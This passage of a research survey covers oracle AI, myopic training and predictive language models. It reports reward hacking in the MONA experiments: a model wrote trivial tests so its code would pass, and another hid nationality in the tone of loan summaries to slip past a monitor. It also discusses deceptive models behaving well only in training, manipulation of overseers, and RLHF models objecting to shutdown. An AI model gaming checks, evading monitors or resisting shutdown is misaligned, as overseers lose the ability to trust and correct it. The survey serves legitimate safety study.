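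Rohin Shah agreed with that conclusion but still favoured myopic training. He argued that simple reward functions often contain small errors that make a catastrophe the best-scoring outcome, whereas small errors in approval rarely do this. In his example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person judging each manoeuvre would not have approved of the circling. Shah was comparing the mistakes people make when they write a reward function with those they make when they judge actions. The equivalence doesn't refute his argument, because it converts a given set of approvals into rewards, errors included.

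Ngo replied that useful approval has to estimate consequences, which brings back the old incentives. If a supervisor approves whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the system learns to gain power whenever power would bring more berries. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove if they noticed the system trying to take over the world. Ngo said a supervisor who noticed could penalise the attempt equally well through an ordinary reward.

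He also described how a system could manipulate its supervisor through the supervisor's own predictions. In his example, a system writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest, is swayed by the propaganda in that prediction, and rates the paragraph more highly. A supervisor who could not predict the later paragraphs in such detail would be safe from them, but Ngo doubted that such a supervisor could train a capable system. Someone overseeing the construction of a rocket, for instance, has to know months ahead which bolts it will need. He thought engineering usually depended more on exact details than persuasion did, so a supervisor who could predict in enough detail to oversee the rocket could also predict the propaganda in enough detail to be swayed by it.

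Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah expected overseers to be more capable than the systems they trained, perhaps because other AI systems would help them, and thought they could then judge actions without always estimating the consequences. Ngo doubted this. Hubinger pointed out that the argument does not apply to imitation. If training scores a model by how closely its output matches what a person did, nobody has to judge the effects of the output, just as nobody reads a counterfactual oracle's scored answers. Ngo accepted this but did not expect imitation to compete with other methods.

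Shah had also suggested waiting until a task was finished before approving each step, so that the overseer could see the results. Ngo, who called this "semi-myopia", said it would make the feedback more accurate but remove the protection, because if a series of steps misled the overseer, every step would earn approval.

### Testing approval on language models

Five years later Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested these claims at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, favours actions that raise the sum of present and future rewards. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

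r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may take as long as necessary and use any help available, including prediction markets or whole research projects, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The MONA paper uses the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control all its later situations and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present ones. The present rewards include the overseer's approval, so the system can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

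Two of the three experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, on two-step tasks. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the model's behavior in the first.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another language model scored the tests only for correctness, not for how much of the problem they covered. The program earned reward for passing the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Across ten repetitions of each method, the model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs. The researchers had told the model to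 act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believed that this affected its learning in subtle ways.

The other task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to remove the nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant, a Welsh woman whom the model should accept, earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The summary emphasised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English woman, whom the model should reject, the summary emphasised that she had very little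 disposable income.

The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both methods. To test whether nationality drove the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and ordinary training exceeded that score. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, so the monitor had little effect on the outcome. The researchers thought the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before they trained it.

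The researchers also used the loan task to test semi-myopia. Instead of rewarding the first step with approval, they passed the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and based the reward on how the decision turned out. Because the copy never changed, the model being trained could not coordinate with its own later self. The model still learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy responded to it. As Ngo had argued, an overseer who looks at results loses the protection.

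The third experiment used a small simulated grid, which allowed longer plans. A program had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01, so a program that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA version did not. Its approval was calculated from how useful each step would be to a well-behaved program, and the researchers added random errors to imitate a less perceptive overseer. With larger errors, the program had to look several steps ahead to finish the task reliably, but some horizon was still long enough for the task and too short for blocking the camera.

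These results support Shah's view that imperfect approval can be enough, at least on small tasks, but they leave Ngo's main objection largely untested. The language models took only two steps, and the first-step reward was a narrow check on tests or summaries that did not require forecasting a long plan. No overseer had to imagine a persuasive text to judge its opening, as the example of the novel would require.

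Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA prevents a system from learning excellent strategies that its overseers can't understand, as well as harmful ones. In 2016 AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never have produced it, since no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand. The researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time, for which better monitoring should be enough, and meant it for systems well beyond human ability. They also noted that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

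MONA does not guarantee a myopic model either. It prevents training from encouraging plans that span several steps, but a model could acquire such plans another way, for instance from a personality its developers gave it.

### Short-sighted motives and uncertainty about copies

Even a model that cares only about the present may behave as though it cared about later episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) showed this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that refuses to press it gives up reward now for more later, as a deceptive model does, so the designers want an agent that always presses.

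Suppose the 10 points are instead taken from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it assigns probability p to being one of those later agents, it expects to gain 1 − 10p points by pressing. It will refuse whenever p is above 10%, even though it cares only about its own reward at this moment.

A second example uses the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, and each wants only points from this round. There is a 50% chance that the game swaps their choices and scores Alice as if she had made Bob's choice, and Bob as if he had made hers. The table gives Alice's points.

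| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no swap possible | 1 | −1 |
| Defect, no swap possible | 2 | −1 |
| Cooperate, 50% chance of a swap | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect, 50% chance of a swap | 0.5 | −1 |

Without the swap, Alice never loses by defecting and sometimes gains. With the swap, each outcome is worth the average of the two players' original payoffs, so she does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. She is still as selfish and short-sighted as before, but she cooperates because she may receive Bob's payoff, which her choice affects.

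If the two players are a model in training and the same model after deployment, the example describes a possible route to deception. A model that can't tell whether it is in training may behave well in case it is, as long as it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

Agents can reach the same result without being unsure of their place, if they know that they all reason alike. In the original version of the button, an agent might conclude that if it presses, its predecessor must have pressed too. It would then expect a total of 1 − 10 = −9 points if it presses and 0 if it refuses, so it refuses. Krueger's learners cooperated with their later selves without reasoning, because their past and present choices were correlated, whereas Xu and Hubinger's agents would cooperate deliberately.

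Knowing that a model is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe, because any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. A perfectly myopic agent can, for example, have the goal "do not press the button". Xu and Hubinger thought training was unlikely to produce the more worrying myopic goals, such as "do well at training".

They proposed looking for a "dumb decision theory", a decision rule that would always defect against copies of itself, never wonder which copy it was and never turn itself into something cleverer. Causal decision theory, the standard rule of counting only the effects that one's action causes, meets most of these requirements. But an agent that follows it would see that other rules do better in such situations and would modify itself to adopt one. One commenter felt "a sense of doom" at the thought of the world depending on people keeping AI systems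 dumb in certain respects as the systems became more capable in others. Another commenter thought that current training methods already push reward-seeking models to defect in these games, given suitable training environments, but still worried about a model's uncertainty over where it is.

### A rule that ignores effects on other agents

Later in 2021, Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a rule of this kind, "lonely causal decision theory", in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An agent following it starts with a causal diagram like those of Everitt and colleagues, with every agent's decisions marked. Before choosing, it traces each path from its own decision to any other agent's decision and cuts the last link. Its own future decisions count as other agents' decisions. It replaces each cut link with a fixed guess about what it would normally do, then picks the action with the best remaining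 effects. The cuts apply only while it chooses, so at other times it can learn accurately how its actions influence people.

Holtman noticed that LCDT is close to the counterfactual oracle. Both break the chain from an answer to people's decisions, the oracle's erasure at the first link and LCDT at the last.

One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems shows how LCDT changes an agent's behavior. An agent has to match a person's choice between two options over several rounds. If the agent fails every round before the last, the person will copy its choice in the last round. Otherwise, the person will choose at random in that round. Suppose there are ten rounds, with 1 point for each match in the first nine and 100 for a match in the tenth. Matching in the first nine rounds earns 9 points and an even chance of 100 more, or 59 on average. Deliberately failing those rounds earns 100, so an agent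 that uses causal decision theory does that. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does can affect the person's last choice, so it has no reason to fail and tries to match in every round.

In another problem, the agent doesn't know whether an overseer is watching. Defecting earns 1 point if the overseer is there and 4 if not. An agent that weighs its influence on the overseer may cooperate until it is probably alone. An LCDT agent always defects, which is what its designers want here. Hubinger explained that the rule was meant to ensure that a system with bad aims would show them in training, where engineers could correct them, and was never meant to make the aims good.

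LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent can't ask someone to open a door, because it believes the request will have no effect. For the same reason, it can't earn a person's approval. It also has trouble with plans of several steps, since each step normally works by influencing what the agent itself does next. Shimi and Hubinger wanted to use it mainly as a simulator. It would predict the answer of some trusted process, such as a person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, and give that answer. Its score would depend only on how well the two answers matched, and its output would affect that score without going through any other agent's decision.

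Hubinger later argued that LCDT at least reduces the problem of specifying myopia to the problem of specifying agency. If engineers could mark which parts of a system's world model are agents, the rest of the rule would be mechanical. He used this to argue that myopia is a simpler and more natural target for training than obedience to humans. But he conceded that defining an agent adds a good deal of complexity, and he did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT.

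The marking is the weakest part, because it protects a person represented as a single decision node but not one represented as a network of neurons, none of which is an agent. A commenter imagined the system reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but had found some inputs to biological neural networks that would achieve its goals. Shimi thought it might help to teach the system how humans talk about agents, because people tend to see agency in too many places rather than too few.

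Joe Collman, another commenter, raised a different problem. Suppose an LCDT agent considers burning someone's kite. It must assume that this won't change the person's choices, which include steering the kite left or right. So in its model the kite has burned, but the person may still be flying it. Almost any action changes what somebody can do later, so nearly every prediction would contain such contradictions. Holtman replied that the calculation would still produce a score, perhaps by modeling the person as miming flying a kite, but that the score might be useless or dangerous. Hubinger accepted the contradictions because they arise only when the agent chooses an action and don't spoil what the system learns.

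Collman also pointed out that an agent that ignores its effects on people will accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger again answered that engineers would see this in training. That is a fair answer for a simulator with a single narrow task, but much less so for a system that acts in the world, because training could itself cause the harm.

If the simulator accurately simulated a person, the simulation would presumably count as an agent, and the system could not then reason properly about how to run or adjust it. Hubinger called this "a real concern" and hoped that the system could simulate agents by means that were not themselves agents. Collman doubted that such a simulation would differ from an agent if it behaved like a person in every respect.

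An LCDT agent can also be manipulated through its uncertainty about whether it is a copy. Someone hostile could run a thousand simulated copies of the agent and use a simple program to reward each one for a chosen action. The rule doesn't cut the links to that program, because no one would call the program an agent. If the real agent thinks it is probably one of the thousand, it will take the action.

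## Are language models oracles by default?

By 2022 large language models resembled the simulator that Shimi and Hubinger had in mind for LCDT. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. That text already exists, so the model cannot improve its score by influencing what people write. Researchers who had debated hypothetical predictors for years could now ask whether companies had built an oracle unintentionally.

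### What the training data leave open

Hudson and Treutlein raised this question in their post about two interacting oracles that forecast semiconductor prices. They considered an oracle trained on historical records, all from before anyone could consult it. No prediction in those records changed an outcome, so the oracle cannot learn from them what to do when its own prediction will change the outcome.

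In the bank example, the probability of a run was 0.3 without a published forecast and 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast p. Suppose the training records cover thousands of similar banks, none of which had a published forecast. At least three kinds of forecaster would fit them:

- one that gives the probability of a run if nobody reads the forecast;
- one that gives a probability that stays correct after people read it;
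- one that gives whichever number has the lowest expected squared error.

All three procedures output 0.3 for every bank in the records, so their training error is the same. For a new bank whose depositors will read the forecast, they output 0.3, 0.4 and 0 respectively. The data underspecify the oracle, because they do not determine which procedure the network learns.

Hudson and Treutlein called an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world when choosing what to predict. An oracle that followed LCDT would be consequence-blind. The forecaster that answers 0 is plainly "consequence-aware". The one that answers 0.4 is harder to classify, because it may have looked for a forecast that would come true, or it may have modelled the bank's future accurately, including a machine that publishes forecasts, without recognising that machine as itself.

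They compared the policies an oracle might learn along three axes. The first is whether the oracle predicts the actual world or a counterfactual one in which its answer has no influence. Predicting a counterfactual world does not guarantee consequence-blindness. A person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle could likewise describe an imaginary world in whatever way has the best effect on the real one. The oracle would be safer if it did not know it existed, but it might infer its existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

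Policies that fit the records can also differ in myopia, which here means considering each prediction separately. Many are non-myopic, and their objectives can favour opposite outcomes. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions does best with a rapid stream of easy ones, while an oracle that minimises its total error does best if nobody asks it anything again. Either has a reason to give a worse answer today if doing so improves its total.

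The remaining axis is whether the oracle reasons causally or acausally. A causal oracle considers only the effects of its answer. An acausal oracle also treats its answer as evidence about what its copies and past and future versions will answer. This can undo the benefit of myopia, as it did for Xu and Hubinger's agents that refused to press the button. An acausal oracle that cares only about today's question might still give a slightly worse answer to make later questions easier, because doing so would be evidence that earlier versions had done the same for it.

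Hudson and Treutlein had some hope that training would favour the safer policies anyway. Honest reporting, for example, is simpler than maximising a score. Both require the oracle to work out the true probabilities, but a score-maximiser must then work out what to report, which gains it nothing on historical data. An honest reporter would also have no preference among the startup's three fixed points, whereas a score-maximiser would avoid 0.8. They also thought myopia was a plausible default and hoped that causal reasoning was one too. But an acausal oracle clever enough to recognise historical data would give the same answers on that data as a causal one, so training could not remove acausal reasoning.

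They concluded that an oracle that ignored both kinds of consequence would be ideal but unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knew how to make one more likely. One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic and wondered why the post discussed anything else. The reply was that nothing in training pushes towards myopia, and that no test could confirm that an oracle was myopic.

### Describing a situation and reading off the result

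Hudson and Treutlein also worked with Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues on *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a much longer study of how to use a predictor safely. They assumed that a pretrained language model is a predictive model of the world, and compared it to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The language model's equivalent of the camera is the whole process by which events lead people to write things, websites publish them and engineers collect them for training.

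A user can condition this predictor by giving it some text and having it predict what would accompany that text if the text were real. To obtain research, the user describes a situation in which good research exists and has the model predict what that research contains. Dai's suggestion of asking a counterfactual oracle for future forum posts works in much the same way, but trying this with a language model requires no erasures.

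Hubinger and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, which is a reasonable prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they presented it as the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution.

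The claim was empty, which illustrates that users can condition a model on what is observed but not on what is true. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, a perfect predictor of the camera's output will predict an image of a diamond. Similarly, a model conditioned on a report that claims to solve a problem will produce the most likely report that makes that claim, which may not solve the problem.

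The prediction also depends on the date the model infers for the text. If the model treats a post dated 2050 as written today and misdated, its prediction will contain no knowledge from 2050. GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper excerpts as inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when the report was dated to a year without midterms. Hubinger and colleagues only weakly concluded that the model treated text from the future as fiction. They thought training on text labelled with its date and web address might help.

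### When the predicted author is another AI

Their main worry was that the predictor might attribute the text to another AI system. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article on the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When asked to give the author at the start of the article instead, it named "Sophia". This is weak evidence, because the model had already been trained further on human feedback, which might have taught it to call itself an AI. But the worry doesn't depend on this test. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans, and by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI systems improve, a model asked to predict outstanding work will increasingly be predicting what an AI would produce.

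If that AI is hostile, the predictor will try to reproduce text written to manipulate the reader. cousin_it had found the same flaw in counterfactual oracles. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and its training data contain no text by a hostile superintelligence, as long as the predictor treats such an AI as possible.

Bayes' rule shows when this explanation becomes more likely than human authorship. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would supply whatever text the user describes. If people would produce such a text one time in ten, the probability that the hostile system wrote it is about 1%. If people would produce it one time in 10,000, the probability is about 91%. The more impressive the requested text, the less likely people are to have written it, and the more the model's answer depends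 on what a hostile system would write.

Hubinger and colleagues drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Without some remedy, the method is safe only if hostile AI was unlikely to begin with, so it does nothing to reduce the danger. The remedies they considered all have costs:

- Users can describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely, for example one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or where enough safety researchers survive a nuclear war to carry on working. But each unlikely detail also makes it more probable that a hostile system has faked the whole scene.
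- Users can ask for many short pieces of research in parallel. They can't feed a year of predicted research back in as the starting point for another year, because a year's work appearing overnight is more suspicious than a year's work appearing in a year. And if each piece independently has a probability p of coming from a hostile system, they should expect one such piece in about every 1/p.
- Engineers can remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. But a hostile system could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
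- Users can simply ask for less, and stay below what the most capable group of people could achieve in perhaps five years.

They accepted that last limit, hoping that work of this quality would be enough to help align the stronger systems that followed.

Because predictions can be self-fulfilling, Hubinger and colleagues thought users would probably have to describe worlds without any powerful AI, not just worlds without hostile AI. Armstrong's erasure has an equivalent for language models, in which people commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then condition on that result. But the model might treat it as a sign that someone had tampered with the generator. Even if it didn't, other predictors might be forecasting the model's answer, as in the case of the two companies.

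They still considered prediction the easiest goal to give a model. Once a model understands the world well, "predict what the camera will show" takes little extra information to specify, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. A deceptive model can avoid storing a complicated goal by working out during training what its trainers want, but this saves little if the goal is already simple. The argument also requires the camera to be simple. For a language model, the camera is the process that produced its text, which the model has to learn. The simplest version the model could learn may be one that allows for every possible source, including a simulation run by somebody who wants to influence its answers.

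### Asking models about time and copies

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions, then compared how models of different sizes answered them before and after further training. Some questions related to myopia, asking whether the model would give up a short-term gain for a larger one later.

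Others concerned Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor has placed two boxes before you. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can no longer change what is inside. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice you would be most pleased to learn you had made. That is taking only the closed box, since people who do so nearly always find the million.

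The further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a preference model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Perez and colleagues found models that chose the long-term gain and took only the closed box. Most of the tendencies they tested for, including objecting to being shut down, generally grew with model size and the amount of RLHF. In many tests, the preference model favoured answers showing these tendencies more strongly than the language model did either before or after RLHF, so more RLHF would probably have strengthened them.

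The results show that RLHF changed which answers the models gave. They don't prove, as a commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post claimed, that a model easily stops being myopic. A perfectly myopic predictor will give patient answers if it is predicting a patient character, just as it will write a villain's lines without sharing the villain's aims. A question about money doesn't test whether a model would sacrifice accuracy on one question to make later ones easier.

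Later studies of patience have the same limitation, and their results conflict. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum up to 60 months later. As models got larger, their choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better. This curve, usually found in people, drops quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The researchers concluded that large models place considerable weight on the future. Their main analysis left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to fit a curve.

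*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a psychological questionnaire with 27 such choices. The answers give each respondent a discount rate k, at which a sum A paid after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today to the models and $43 to the people. When the researchers told two smaller models to answer as heroin users, k rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the human study, k was about twice as high among heroin users. A model that predicts what a character would say should shift in this way, so it is doubtful that the original k measured the model's own preference.

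*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less consistent choices. A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait as the delay gets shorter or the later payment gets larger, but most of the models the paper tested, including several trained to reason at length, did not follow this pattern. In an exchange recorded in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model wrote that it had no preferences about money and had estimated how people usually answer. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but this one fits the change in the heroin-user test.

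DTBench now provides a more careful test of decision theory. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Caspar Oesterheld, who also worked on scoring rules for performative predictions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer about what a theory implies, and the other 130 test which course the model itself favours. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Oesterheld and others had reported the same trend in 2025.

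Scores on the 130 attitude questions need careful interpretation. One example, from a discussion of the evaluation under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that the program it is checking will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, and this counted as a "causal" answer, though someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily say no too. Emery Cooper found that questions like this accounted for 16 of the answers in which the model seemed to depart from evidential theory. The models may also have read the arguments. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll in which every model took only the closed box, suggests as one explanation that they learned this from people who write about decision theory online.

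Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, completing the change somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its highest cooperation rate, 70%, at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting as similarity increased further.

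The models' written reasoning usually appealed to their own payoff, and as similarity rose it more often included the argument that similar players would make the same choice. This is the acausal reasoning that Hudson and Treutlein feared in a myopic oracle, and many current models can evidently use it. But the researchers gave the models a game to win and told them how similar their opponent was. Nobody has shown that a model asked for a forecast would distort it to cooperate with its own later versions. Some of the cooperation also had little basis in sound reasoning, since Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

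### Training models to act

All of this assumes that a language model is a predictor, and training by reward puts that in doubt. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fine-tuning, the further training after pretraining, might only select one of the situations that the pretrained model can already predict, much as a prompt does. Or it might produce a model that can no longer be understood as a predictor, and then none of their safety methods would apply. They did not know which was true of RLHF.

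There is a mathematical case for the more hopeful view. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Let p(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer x, r(x) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives x a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(r(x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a helpful answer has a probability of 0.1 and earns 1 point, while all other answers earn nothing. With β = 0.5, its probability rises to about 0.45, as if the user had given the predictor a hint that the answer would be helpful. With β = 0.1, it rises above 0.999, and the answer's probability in ordinary text hardly matters.

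The formula also covers a model that acts, if x stands for a whole series of actions. For example, a model might write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again, with a reward at the end if the program works. Conditioning on a high reward then means favouring series of actions that produce the rewarded result. Such a system is an agent, even if the mathematics also describes it as a conditioned predictor.

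This changes the problem that Hudson and Treutlein described. Their oracle had no influence on outcomes during training, so it might or might not use its influence if it later had some. A model trained to act influences outcomes constantly during training and is rewarded for doing it well. Hudson and Treutlein also distinguished an oracle that tries to be accurate when it makes a prediction from one that tries to have been accurate once the result is known. The difference matters only if the system can affect the result after predicting it. A programming agent that estimates that a job will take two hours can do this, for example by skipping the tests to finish on time.

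Hubinger and colleagues had foreseen why developers might do this. A model trained to manage its own reasoning can divide a problem into parts that suit its abilities, while one that predicts a human's step-by-step reasoning divides it into parts that suit a human. They called this a serious problem for the competitiveness of their approach. Gwern similarly argued that a system gains by choosing what to think about. Training a model to manage its own reasoning also affects how far people can trust that reasoning. Text that predicts what a careful person would write is roughly as trustworthy as that person, but reward can favour any reasoning that leads to a high score.

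By July 2026 Anthropic was testing its model Claude Opus 5 for misuse as an agent that writes code and operates computers, and for whether it could run an influence campaign by itself. A version trained only to be helpful was still far from able to run one. Most of these tests would be pointless for a system that only predicts text and takes no actions. Developers who want an oracle can still stop after pretraining, but their model will lack the abilities that later training adds. They also cannot tell from the training data which of the bank's three forecasters they have.

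## How many people worked on this, and with how much money

A few dozen people wrote about oracles, myopia and partial agency between 2014 and 2023, and most of them were also working on something else. Stuart Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Tom Everitt and several of his co-authors were at DeepMind, and Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein wrote about underspecified oracles while in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Others, such as Wei Dai, contributed mainly through forum posts and comments.

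The busiest year was 2019, when DeepMind published its two papers on causal diagrams, Cohen described an agent in a sealed room, Hubinger proposed looking for myopic models, Demski wrote most of his sequence and Armstrong ran his contest. By 2023 most of these people had moved on to other subjects.

### Where the researchers were in 2023

The best evidence on staffing and funding comes from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), by Gavin Leech and colleagues. They tried to list every line of technical AI safety research that someone had recently worked on, and to estimate each one's full-time staff and funding. They relied on public documents and private correspondence where they could, and warned that the list probably contained more than ten mistakes. The table shows where they placed some of the people who had earlier worked on oracles and related questions.

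| Researcher | Earlier subject | Subject in 2023 | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Armstrong | Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles | Teaching AI to extend human concepts to new situations | 4 |
| Tom Everitt | Causal diagrams of incentives | Causal models of agents | 4 to 8 |
| Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter | An agent in a sealed room | Formal predictions of power-seeking | 3 |
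| David Krueger | Hidden incentives to change the data | Several topics, in his own lab | 12 |
| Steve Byrnes | The case for oracle research | Human social instincts as a model for AI | 1 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Scoring rules for forecasts that change outcomes | Game theory for AI systems | 7 |
| Rubi Hudson | Oracles that influence what they predict | Performative prediction | 1 |

Only Hudson's entry was directly about how a predictor influences the outcome. The main list had no entry for oracles or myopia. Myopic training came up once, among the partial measures that Leech and colleagues expected the field to "throw together" in the hope that enough of them would work.

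The staff estimates in the main list add up to about 440 full-time people, excluding roughly 1,000 others who were adjusting commercial models with human feedback and similar methods. The total is rough because more than ten entries have no estimate and some people appear under several headings. By these figures, about 0.2% of the staff worked on performative prediction. Adding the three people in Cohen and Hutter's group raises the share to about 1%, although by then they mostly studied power-seeking.

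The share also depends on what counts as related work. The company Conjecture had about 11 people and several million dollars for "cognitive emulation", a plan to train a tool AI of limited ability that reasons roughly as people do. Elicit, which grew out of the research organisation Ought, had $9 million. It wanted to supervise how a system reasons and not just what results it gets, which is close to the idea of rewarding approval. Neither company set out to learn whether a forecaster would gain by changing the event it forecasts, but a generous count could include both, which would make the field look several times larger.

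University research is mostly missing from these numbers. Leech and colleagues did not look for academics who don't describe their work as alignment, such as many of the people who study performative prediction in machine-learning departments. The count of one person therefore covers only AI safety researchers, and more people worldwide were studying the same mathematics.

### The money

The easiest sum to trace is the $1,000 in prize money that Armstrong offered in 2019, in a contest for good questions to put to an oracle. In *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* (2019), he reported that some entrants had clearly not understood how the oracles worked. Dai, the only person to comment, suggested keeping some of the money for criticism, since someone who found a flaw in another person's entry without submitting their own would earn nothing.

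Armstrong announced the results almost a year after he opened the contest. Dai received $350 for the best counterfactual questions. Armstrong also adopted something like Dai's suggestion and gave Paul Christiano $50 for a critique of Hubinger's entry.

Hudson received $33,200 from Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The money was for work on competing forecasters, the subject of his 2024 theorem. This is the only sum in Leech and colleagues' list that went entirely to one of the questions about oracles. They recorded DeepMind as the funder of Cohen and Hutter's group but gave no amount, and described the funding for Everitt's group as a small fraction of DeepMind.

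Other money reached the subject indirectly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, had just given SERI MATS $185,000, but the programme trained people in many subjects. The Long-Term Future Fund often pays individuals to learn, change careers or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000. These grants pay for a person's time, so even a complete list of recipients would not show how much of that time went into myopia.

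McAleese (2023), in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, gives the wider picture. He went through the funders' grant databases and counted only work meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI. For 2023 he arrived at these figures:

- $46 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder;
- $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund;
- $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, on the assumption that two-thirds of its grants were for AI safety;
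- about $32 million a year spent by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture on their own safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million.

For the companies, he multiplied the number of safety staff by an average salary and doubled the result to cover offices, computers and other costs. He based the doubling on tax returns, in which total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

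The four figures add up to about $112 million. Some of this may be counted twice, because Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year, so $110 million is a reasonable round number. Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave a similar figure of about $100 million for 2023 in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. Hudson's grant was about 0.03% of $110 million.

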